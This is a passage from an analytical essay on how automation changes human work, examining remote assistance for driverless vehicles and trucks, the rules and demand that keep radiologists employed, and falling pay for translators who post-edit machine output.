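Aurora did not disclose how often its trucks ask for help, and Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies". The other six companies (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) also declined to give the rate, and none of the published replies includes a ratio of assistants to vehicles. Markey did not question Kodiak.

Waymo calls its ratio of cars to assistants confidential, but its reply to Markey allows a rough estimate. Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Each assistant covers fewer cars than that, because some cars are parked or charging. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars would be moving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. Human drivers would need about 267,000 hours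 a week to cover the same distance at that speed, while the assistants are on duty for about 11,800 hours, or 4% as many.

Remote assistance preserves about one hour of work in 25, and less if Waymo's cars drive more slowly than 15 miles an hour. Assistants spend some of that time checking whether a car is empty or clean, not solving driving problems. About half of them work in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that those workers don't need a US driver's licence, but requiring one would mainly move the jobs.

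The closest available figure for how many driverless trucks one person can monitor is a target. Transport Topics reported in February 2025 that Aurora initially aimed to have one person monitoring ten trucks. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, three days one week and four the next, which averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one desk around the clock takes four people. At that ratio, a fleet of 200 trucks would need 20 desks and 80 specialists, before allowing for holidays and illness. If each truck drove 20 hours a day and each human driver drove 50 hours a week, the same fleet would need 560 drivers.

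Some exceptions need a person on the spot. In early 2025, Aurora had to send someone out to a truck on about one trip in five, and it hoped to reach one in ten by April. Chris Urmson, its chief executive, called these visits expensive and said some, such as those for flat tyres, would always be necessary. Suppose a visit takes three hours of a technician's time, including travel, and a trip between Dallas and Houston takes four hours. (The three hours are a guess.) Per trip, the work comes to:

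| Work per four-hour trip | Visits on one trip in five | Visits on one trip in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Remote specialist, one per ten trucks | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Roadside visits | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Total, as a share of the driving time | 25% | 17.5% |

Roadside visits could therefore take as much labour as remote advice, and better driving software does little to reduce tyre problems. Even in this best case, exception work accounts for at most a quarter of the hours in trucking on these assumptions.

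Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when they are too busy, will call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of available cars. A shortage of assistants can therefore limit the size of the service, at least for an hour or a day.

### Whether the list of hard situations gets shorter

Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave Markey the most specific evidence that vehicles improve. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles, such as something blocking a lane. After Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share fell to about 6%.

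The smaller share of requests about obstacles could reflect fewer requests overall or more requests about other things. Suppose that in 2022 a certain number of miles produced 100 requests, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten kept coming at the same rate, the same distance now produces less than one request about obstacles, and total requests have fallen by 89%. If the total stayed at 100, six requests are now about obstacles and 94 about other things. That could happen if Motional started driving in harder places, or if the cars now get far enough to meet problems that obstacles used to keep them from reaching. Motional did not say which case is closer to what happened.

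Waymo makes a broader claim but gives no figure. It says that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile and that it expects this to continue. It also says that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers. A count of requests therefore exaggerates how much help the cars need, although an assistant may already have started looking at a request when the software resolves it.

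Companies can also learn from the requests, as Amodei expects. Motional says the paths its assistants approve can become training data, and Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product.

Fleet growth increases the need for assistants. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Waymo is expanding its fleet toward 20,000 vehicles. At its present ratio, Waymo would then need about 470 assistants on duty instead of 70. To manage with 70, it would have to cut the assistance time per vehicle by about 85%. The number of assistants could easily multiply for some years, while the number of drivers those cars replace grows much faster.

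### Aurora's record and the observer's return

Aurora started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. At first, an observer rode in the back on some trips. Within weeks, truck manufacturer PACCAR asked for a person in the driver's seat because its base vehicle contained prototype parts. Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, wrote that Aurora did not consider this necessary for safety but had respected its partner's request. The observer moved to the front seat but did not operate the truck.

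That observer's job did not include handling exceptions, since the software was still responsible for pulling over if the truck met a problem. The observer was there because the manufacturer was cautious about its own parts, which fits the view that people stay for reasons outside the automated workflow. This did not protect the job for long, because Aurora could buy trucks from another manufacturer. Its second-generation system, launched in July 2026, runs on tractors from International Motors and needs no observer.

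According to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), a roadside assistance specialist may still ride in the back on longer routes to help with problems. On those trips, Aurora saves no hours of human presence. Apparently, breakdowns are rare enough for Aurora to leave the cab empty on short routes, but costly enough on remote roads to justify sending someone on long ones.

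PACCAR's chief executive said in July that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Volvo, which has begun autonomous deliveries in Texas with factory-built trucks, plans to run them without a driver from the first quarter of 2027.

Driverless trucks have still not driven far. Aurora had driven 6,000 driverless miles by mid-May 2025 and more than 100,000 by the third-quarter review covered in FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) gives 440,000 autonomous miles as of June 2026, which would take one long-haul driver between four and five years at roughly 100,000 miles a year.

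Aurora had 25 trucks operating at the end of July 2026 and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. The engineering firm Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment to the trucks, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). In the second quarter, Aurora earned $2 million in revenue, spent $211 million on research and development, and lost $270 million. Most of the human work behind those 25 trucks was therefore probably engineering, which does not provide jobs for truckers.

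### Kodiak's oilfield trucks

Kodiak began with a much narrower task, and its trucks have worked without a driver at low speeds for Atlas Energy Solutions since December 2024. By the end of September 2026, Kodiak had delivered 37 of these trucks, and they had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). One driver working 2,500 hours a year would need 23 years to do the same. Judging by Aurora's mileage, Kodiak has therefore replaced more hours of human work than Aurora has, but on roads where less can go wrong.

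Removing the driver on public highways has taken longer. Kodiak plans to start with five trucks for IKEA on a 219-mile stretch of I-45 between Dallas and Houston. Fisher (2026), in *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*, described the launch as still approaching on 1 December.

Kodiak's Autonomy Readiness Measure tracks how much of its safety preparation the company has finished, including simulations and documentation. The measure stood at 93% in September (Kodiak AI, 2026), and *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) reports that it had reached 99% by the third-quarter earnings call. It doesn't measure what share of situations the truck can handle or how many people will be on call.

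Kodiak aims to have 200 unsupervised trucks by the end of 2027 and 5,000 by the end of 2029. It had $114 million in cash and securities at the end of September 2026 and expected to use at least $42 million in the following quarter, so the larger target depends on raising more money or earning much more.

### The rest of a trucker's job

A long-haul trucker does much besides drive. When the cab is empty, those duties pass to other people, and only some of them are exceptions:

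| Duty | Who is likely to do it | Type of remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an unusual scene on the road | Remote specialist | Exception |
| Changing a blown tyre or fixing a breakdown | Roadside technician | Exception |
| Setting out warning triangles after a stop | Roadside technician, unless the law accepts lights on the cab | Exception |
| Inspecting the truck before it leaves | Trained staff at the terminal | Duty never automated |
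| Moving the trailer through yards and city streets | Local driver | Duty never automated |
| Loading, unloading and securing the freight | Warehouse workers | Duty never automated |
| Delivery papers and calls to the customer | Office staff, with software | Partly automated duty |

A rule can create an exception that a driverless truck cannot handle. US law requires a driver who stops on the road to place warning triangles on the ground. Aurora proposed using lights mounted on the cab instead, but in December 2024 the federal trucking regulator refused, calling them insufficient. Aurora then sued to overturn the decision.

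Yard work and local driving probably take more hours of human work than the exceptions do. Driverless trucks often run between terminals beside the highway, as Volvo's do for the logistics company DSV, so someone still has to bring the trailer from the customer's warehouse and deliver it at the other end. Even Kodiak's planned 219-mile route for IKEA covers only part of the way from the distribution centre to the store.

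These duties preserve work for people, but not necessarily for long-haul drivers. A trucker in Ohio can't easily take a shift moving trailers around a terminal in Dallas. Aurora has retrained some former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote specialists, but with one desk for every ten trucks, there would be room for only about one in seven.

### How many driving hours are at stake

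Mohan and Vaishnav (2022), in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*, used 2017 US shipment data to estimate what share of long-haul hours automation could replace if software drove the highway and humans drove the city streets at each end. The estimate depends mostly on weather. Automation affects about 10% of long-haul hours if the trucks work only in the southern states where companies were testing them, about half if they work across the country but only in the warmer months, and 94% if they can drive anywhere in any season.

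The 94% figure covers hours at the wheel. If remote specialists and roadside technicians added back 17.5% of those hours, as in the more favourable column of the trip calculation above, the net saving would be about 78%. Exception handling would therefore offset about a sixth of the lost hours. Bad weather currently preserves far more driving hours than that, but it would stop doing so once the software could drive safely in snow.

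Long-haul drivers are also a minority of truckers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy and tractor-trailer drivers in 2024 and expected slight growth over the following decade. Viscelli (2018), in *Driverless?*, put the number of long-distance jobs at risk at about 294,000. Like Mohan and Vaishnav, he assumed that people would still do the local driving, and he expected new local jobs to pay worse. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, estimated 300,000 to 400,000 and argued that forecasts of millions of lost jobs relied on a miscount of truckers and left out their work besides driving. On these estimates, highway automation threatens 13% to 18% of heavy and tractor-trailer driving jobs.

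It is too early to test any of this using the total number of truckers. Even if Kodiak reached 5,000 trucks in 2029 and each replaced 2.8 drivers, the 14,000 lost jobs would be 0.6% of the total, too few to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary change in freight demand. If driverless trucks make long-distance freight much cheaper, demand could also grow and create local driving jobs at both ends of the route.

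A few figures for each route would nearly settle how much work the exceptions create: the miles driven with an empty cab, the requests a person answered, the minutes each request took, the assistants on duty per moving truck, and the hours spent on roadside visits. Amodei's argument holds only if answered requests per mile keep falling on the same route. Figures from new routes would show whether the software has to learn everything again in a new place.

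The AV Safety Data Act, proposed by Senator Edward J. Markey, would supply some of this data. According to a 2026 letter from his office, it would make the federal road-safety regulator require reports of miles travelled and unplanned stoppages. It is unclear whether the act would cover staff hours, and a truck that slows for a funeral procession, gets advice and drives on might never appear in the reports.

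## Radiology: exceptions, or law, demand and other duties?

The rule about warning triangles is a small obstacle for driverless trucks, but in American radiology, which interprets X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, rules affect almost every case. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Even when software reads a chest X-ray correctly, the hospital still needs a doctor to sign the report. Radiology is therefore the best-known case for the third view, that people keep their jobs mainly because of law, demand and duties outside the automated workflow.

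### Hinton's prediction and the record since

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and ten years have now passed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

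American radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez reported 7,469 job postings, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology jobs from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

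Radiology AI products multiplied over the same period. Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, counts 25 on the US market in 2016. By September 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had 1,614 AI devices on its list, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts radiology's share at 76%, or about 1,230. The list overstates the number of different products, because new versions of old devices can get their own entries. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, also warn that authorisation does not mean adoption. Only about 30% of US radiologists used AI in routine work in 2025.

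Hinton's forecast was plainly wrong about employment. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) goes further and attributes the rise in radiologists' numbers to AI that made them more effective and so more in demand. That is hard to reconcile with a decade in which most radiologists did not use AI routinely. Older patients, wider insurance coverage and emergency doctors who order scans to save time or avoid lawsuits are likelier causes. Because the software mostly did little of radiologists' work, the fact that they kept their jobs is weaker evidence of what would happen if it did a lot.

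### Sorting Mousa's reasons

Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives three reasons why radiologists are still in demand: models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, regulators and insurers resist software that works alone, and reading scans is less than half of the job. She adds that faster scanning leads doctors to order more scans. Only the first of these reasons concerns cases that are too hard for the software.

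Developers usually train models on clear images with an unambiguous diagnosis and leave out pictures that are blurry, too dark or taken at an odd angle. Hospitals then use the models on such pictures. In a 2022 study, a pneumonia model performed worse when the disease was mild or when another lung condition looked like it. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because staples leave bright streaks in the image.

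A model's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its test data, perhaps because the scanners differ slightly. Among models authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. The drop may affect every scan at the new hospital, not just rare cases. The hospital therefore has to do upkeep on the tool, by testing or retraining it, before using it.

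Many scans never reach a model. Most tools answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT shows a lung nodule. About 60% of tools are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of US scans, and there are few for the spine or the thyroid. Reading a thyroid scan that no software has analyzed is work that nobody has automated, rather than exception handling.

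Newer tools may narrow this gap. In June 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation, which speeds up review, to two generative AI tools that interpret a whole chest X-ray and draft the report (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The radiologist keeps final approval with one of them, Aidoc's First Read, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

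Mousa's reasons sort as follows:

| Why a person is still needed | Type of remaining work | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Blurry image, mild disease, confusing staples | Exception, because the software fails | Better models |
| New hospital or new scanner | Upkeep, and exceptions until it is done | Local testing and retraining |
| Type of scan that no tool covers | Duty never automated | Broader models |
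| Scan that software reads correctly but may not report | Exception, because of a rule | New rules on approval, insurance and payment |
| Talking to doctors, supervising scans, teaching | Duty never automated | Software or other staff taking over those duties |
| Extra scans because scanning is faster | Growth in demand | Software that reports the extra scans alone |

Scans that software is not allowed to report complicate the comparison between the views because they resemble the refund shop's requests above $200. If they count as exceptions, US rules make almost every scan an exception, and the view that exceptions protect jobs would be true by definition. But that view depends on software always leaving cases that somebody has to settle. A scan that needs only a signature would stop being an exception as soon as the rule changed, so it belongs with the third view.

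### Approval, insurance and payment

The FDA requires more evidence for autonomous software than for assistive software, which leaves the reading and the signature to a physician. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that it performs as well as a tool already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that the software will reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as a blurry one or one from an unusual machine. Because no doctor would be reading the scans, a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

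In April 2026 the FDA refused to loosen the assistive route. Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt four types of radiology software from review before sale, under certain conditions, arguing in part that radiologists would readily notice if a tool's performance changed. The FDA disagreed, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A doctor looking at a suspicious spot on a mammogram often cannot tell whether the software is right until the patient has had a biopsy. The FDA added that over several years it had put every application for one class of these tools on hold, in each case partly because of weak performance tests or results.

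That reasoning weakens the case for the doctor's signature as a safeguard. If radiologists cannot reliably tell when the software is wrong, requiring them to read every scan protects patients only to the extent that radiologists form their own judgement before seeing the software's.

Insurers are a separate obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Their contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital without cover can't risk letting software sign reports, even if the FDA has cleared it. The vendor could accept liability instead, as the maker of one autonomous eye-screening tool does for clinics that follow its instructions.

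Payment is another reason to keep radiologists, since a hospital that let software report a Medicare patient's scan would save the radiologist's time but lose the fee. This rule may matter more to a commercial hospital than the others, because it applies however accurate the software becomes.

There is a good case that exceptions are still the real cause. Rules for autonomous software are strict largely because software fails on odd cases, and the eye-screening tool passed review by rejecting poor photographs and patients outside its intended use. If models became dependable on such cases, the FDA and insurers would have less reason to object. But someone would still have to change the payment rule, and radiologists, who have jobs to protect, have some influence over that. In 2020 two US radiology societies urged the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, arguing, perhaps rightly, that the necessary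 level of safety was a long way off, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

### The 36% figure

People who argue that AI cannot replace radiologists often point out that radiologists spend only 36% of their time reading scans. The figure comes from a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012. They spent the rest of their time supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and checking or changing orders for scans.

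If every radiologist spent 36% of their time reading scans, software that did all the reading instantly would still leave 64% of the work, and the same radiologists could handle at most 56% more scans. But a reader commenting on Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely, see almost no patients and have little contact with other doctors. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. In a ten-hour shift, that is one every three to four minutes, which leaves little time for anything else. If reading takes 90% of such a radiologist's time, perfect software would leave 10% of the job.

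The figure is also 14 years old and comes from three hospitals, a small sample even of hospital work. It supports the claim that other duties protect some radiologists, but those who only read scans have much less protection.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that when AI takes over reading scans, doctors spend more time on their other tasks. This happens only if the hospital wants more of those tasks done and wants a radiologist to do them. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries that capable AI will instead tempt hospitals to replace a specialist with a primary care doctor, or a doctor with a nurse.

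### More scans, and who reads them

Elastic demand has protected radiologists before. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year of switching, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologist lost a job, according to Mousa. The median time to report an X-ray for a patient discharged from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38, and doctors ordered more imaging. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and whole-body CT scans, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

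The 60% rise would more than offset a 27% gain in productivity, but not a 98% gain. So if hospitals elsewhere saw the same gains as Vancouver, CT scans must have grown faster than imaging as a whole. Scanners were also getting faster at the time, so it's hard to say how much of the extra demand came from quicker reading.

Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, while the number of radiologists grew by 10% over ten years. This gap probably explains more of the high pay and unfilled posts than anything about AI does.

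Radiologists still had to read digital images, so every extra scan brought extra work. If software could report scans without a radiologist, patients might get twice as many chest X-rays while hospitals needed more radiologists only for the scans the software passed on. Elastic demand would therefore create more radiology jobs only if the law required radiologists to read scans or the software left them exceptions to handle.

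### What happened when software joined the reading

Mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer, has the longest record of partial automation in radiology. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with it than without it. Medicare started paying for its use in 2001, eventually at $7 extra per screening mammogram. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of US mammograms.

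The software did little good in practice. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Another study compared the software with double reading, in which two radiologists look at each mammogram. Two readers found more cancers than one and called slightly fewer women back for further tests, while using the software detected no more cancers and led to 10% more callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

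One reason was that doctors relied on the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, 20 specialists read mammograms with the software's marks, and a second group read the same films without them. The specialists with the software found barely half of the cancers, while the second group found 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors were reassured when they saw no mark. This kind of software created work through more callbacks and biopsies, and it also missed exceptions that nobody caught.

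Today's software is better. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes the largest recent study, PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists read 260,739 of the cases with AI support and the others without. With AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 they found without it, and called slightly fewer women back. At that rate, AI support led to about 260 additional cancers being found.

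Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If radiologists tended to switch it on for suspicious cases, the comparison would overstate its benefit. PRAIM is good evidence that AI can help radiologists find more cancer, but because it kept double reading, it did not test what happens when software replaces a reader.

Replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with software would halve the number of initial human readings, whatever the mix of cases. The saving in hours would be smaller, because a second radiologist would have to settle disagreements between the first and the software. If the radiologist and the software disagreed on 5% of mammograms, 1,000 women would need 1,050 human readings instead of 2,000 (assuming two radiologists now always agree), and the 50 extra readings would probably take longer than average.

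On other types of scan, assistive AI has so far had mixed effects on reading time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which findings are false. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, and the software finds nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The radiologist then has about 59 flags to check, about 50 of them false, and still has to read all 1,000 scans. The software may save a patient's life by moving an urgent scan to the front of the queue, but it doesn't reduce the radiologist's work.

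Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that AI adds work and gives him more decisions to make every day. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main US radiology association, made a similar argument against a proposed 2.5% cut in Medicare's fees for many procedures, which was meant to reflect greater efficiency. ACR's *State Scope of Practice Bills Are a Major Topic in 2026* says that AI tools and sharper images have not reduced workload. Langlotz and Moriarity had less reason to say this than an association resisting a fee cut.

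Tools that draft report text tend to save radiologists more time than tools that detect abnormalities. Chang says Rad AI's software, which drafts the conclusions of reports, saves radiologists close to an hour per shift, or nearly a tenth of a ten-hour shift. That estimate comes from the company that sells the software.

Radiology practices also have to look after the AI software, which is work that did not exist before the tools arrived. The American College of Radiology says it approved its first practice standard for imaging AI in 2026, and it describes Assess-AI as a registry that helps practices monitor how well their tools perform.

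### Reports without a radiologist

Europe has gone further than the United States in clearing AI to read scans on its own. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained EU clearance for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first such clearance for screening mammograms.

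European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. Under the new certificate, Vara's software can report the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate does not cover women who already have symptoms. Separate software monitors changes in the equipment, the cancer detection rate and the share of women called back. If any of these moves outside its limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram.

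The software could greatly reduce the number of readings radiologists do. Two radiologists now read each mammogram, so 1,000 mammograms take 2,000 readings. Suppose the software reported 600 of the 1,000, a share Vara has not promised. The other 400 would take 800 readings if both radiologists still read them, or 400 if only one did. About 370 of those 400 would also be normal, since only about 30 in 1,000 mammograms are abnormal. Most of the exceptions would therefore be scans of healthy women that the software could not confidently clear, and better software could clear many of these scans.

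Returning to full reading cancels some of the saving. A site used to 800 readings would suddenly need 2,000, perhaps because it had bought a new mammography machine. Somebody has to keep enough qualified readers available, much as a fleet of driverless trucks needs people on call.

There has been no effect on jobs so far. National guidelines determine whether a programme may use the software this way, no programme has to, and Vara does not expect any to switch immediately. The evidence is also thin, because the study Vara cites most, PRAIM, tested a different way of working. But Vara says its software already serves more than half of Germany's organised screening programme, so if the German guidelines changed to allow this use, it could spread quickly.

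In the United States, the strongest push to replace radiologists with AI has come from an employer. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal" of radiologists if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026) reports that AI would read every scan first and radiologists would see only those that looked abnormal. Katz wants to save money as radiologists become more expensive. In April, Jack Brunner, the radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

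Katz's plan would divide hospital work as in the refund department, with AI handling the ordinary cases and people handling the exceptions. He names regulation as the obstacle, which fits the third view. Brunner's side can point to the 20-point drops in accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals. Under Katz's plan, nobody would look at a scan that the software wrongly called normal, even though these exceptions would be the most dangerous to patients.

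### If the rules changed and accuracy did not

Suppose that the FDA, insurers and Medicare all accepted reports from today's software. Hospitals would still have reason to limit it to common scans on which it does well, such as screening mammograms and some chest X-rays. Imagine that those scans take up 40% of radiologists' reading time. The effect would depend on how much else each radiologist does:

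| | Hospital radiologist | Remote reader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent reading | 36% | 90% (assumed) |
| Share of all working hours saved | 14% | 36% |
| Growth in remaining work needed to restore the hours | 17% | 56% |
| Time this takes if work grows as fast as caseloads did from 2018 to early 2025 | 4 to 5 years | About 13 years |

Hospital radiologists would be little affected, because hospitals could leave some posts unfilled for a few years while demand caught up. Remote readers would lose work, particularly those who mostly read common scans, though some could move into the vacant hospital posts. The 40% is a guess, and the table assumes that new scans would be the same mix as old ones. If the growth were mainly in scans that software reports alone, demand would take longer to restore the lost hours, or might never restore them.

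On these numbers, law protects a good deal of reading work but only a modest part of the hospital job, which other duties protect more. Exceptions would matter more after the change, because radiologists would be left with the scans the software could not clear. The number of such scans would then fall with each better model, as Amodei expects, unless rising demand offset the decline.

The best radiologists' pay might even rise. Ide and Talamàs's model implies that the most knowledgeable people earn more when AI is allowed to do more than advise.

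The number of radiologists would change slowly in either direction, because a US radiology residency often lasts five or six years. Hospitals that expected to need fewer radiologists would probably offer fewer residency places well before they dismissed anyone. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement will put students off the specialty and worsen the shortage. A worse shortage would give Katz and other hospital managers a stronger reason to ask for software that reports on scans without a radiologist.

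## Translation: employment and pay when people correct the machine

Radiologists' pay rose as AI tools spread through their field, but many translators have had their rates cut by half or more, and part of their work is now correcting what software has written. Translation is therefore the best test of the fourth view, that people stay in work on worse terms. On this view, software takes over the part of a job that justified its pay. Employers still need somebody for the rest, but they pay for it as a lesser task, however much skill it takes.

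### How post-editing works

Post-editing means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes the usual arrangement for television subtitles:

1. An agency runs the client's text through translation software.
2. It sends the draft to a freelancer, at a lower rate than it would pay for a full translation.
3. The freelancer compares the draft with the original, then corrects and polishes it.

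The refund agent passes on only some of its requests, so the clerks never see most of them. A translation system usually delivers a complete text without marking where it went wrong. Users quoted in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) complain that Google Translate sometimes drops words from Chinese texts and that DeepL omits whole paragraphs from Spanish ones. Someone who reads only the translation might never notice a missing paragraph. Mao and Zheng (2026) point out in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities* that language models' mistakes can be fluent, which also makes checking harder.

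A careful translator correcting machine output checks every sentence, because only checking shows which ones are wrong. Suppose a text has 100 sentences of 20 words, ten of them wrong. Checking a sentence against the original takes two minutes, and repairing a wrong one takes another four. The translator spends 200 minutes checking and 40 repairing, or four hours. Translating the text from scratch at 400 words an hour would take five hours. If the software had reliably marked the ten wrong sentences, the job would have taken one hour.

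This invented example shows why better software helps post-editors less than one might expect. Halving the errors saves only 20 minutes, because checking takes just as long. The larger saving comes when the client decides that errors are rare enough to skip the check, and the translator then loses all four hours of work. The Financial Times reports that more companies are beginning to skip it.

Software that estimates the quality of each translated sentence could make post-editing more like exception handling. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 translation professionals and lists working with such tools as part of the post-editor's job. For now, 90% to 98% of the respondents who use machine translation or language models do at least some post-editing.

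Post-editors' corrections, like the refund clerks' decisions, can help train the software. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) notes that platforms that hand out translation work collect more and more data from it to improve their software.

### What a post-edited word pays

A translator who writes 400 words an hour at 20 cents a word earns $80 an hour. If the post-editing rate is 10 cents a word, she needs to edit 800 words an hour to earn the same. At 500 words an hour, the speed in the example above, she earns $50. She could reach 800 by checking each sentence for just over a minute instead of two, but she would probably miss more errors.

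Actual rate cuts vary more widely. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said that agencies in her field had roughly halved their rates per word. A Boing Boing article quoted by Hult (2026) in *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* gives rates of 5 to 15 cents a word for post-editing and 15 to 30 cents for human translation. According to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, post-edited translation costs clients about 40% less.

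None of these reports measures how much faster translators work, so the table shows the speed each rate cut requires, and what happens to hourly earnings at two assumed speeds:

| Change in rate | Speed needed to earn the same per hour | Hourly earnings if 25% faster | Hourly earnings if twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles, $5 to $1.50 a minute | 3.3 times the old speed | 38% of before | 60% of before |
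| Middle of the Boing Boing ranges, 22.5 to 10 cents a word | 2.3 times | 56% | 89% |
| Legal, financial and academic texts, cut by half | 2 times | 63% | 100% |
| Client's price down 40%, all of it taken from the translator | 1.7 times | 75% | 120% |

The last row shows that post-editing can pay better than translating. It pays less per word but lets translators finish more words an hour, according to Understanding AI. Whether a translator earns more depends on how much the agency cuts the rate and how good the draft is. Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that thorough checking is "two or three times harder" than translating and pays half as much. If checking takes him as long as translating, he earns half as much an hour.

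Hourly earnings also leave out whether there is enough work. A translator who used to get 400,000 words a year at 20 cents a word earned $80,000. If the same clients send her the same texts for post-editing at 10 cents, she earns $40,000 however fast she works. To recover her old income, she has to find another 400,000 words to post-edit. For every post-editor to do the same, the total amount of paid translation would have to double.

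虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) reports that rates for written translation in China have fallen from 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters to 150–200. The older rate is what one company charged for high-end work in 2017, so the comparison exaggerates the fall for an average text. Since 2024, though, Chinese agencies have repeatedly lowered their rates and stopped paying for repeated words, and offers of 30 or 40 yuan for simple texts are common.

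### Google Translate and American translators

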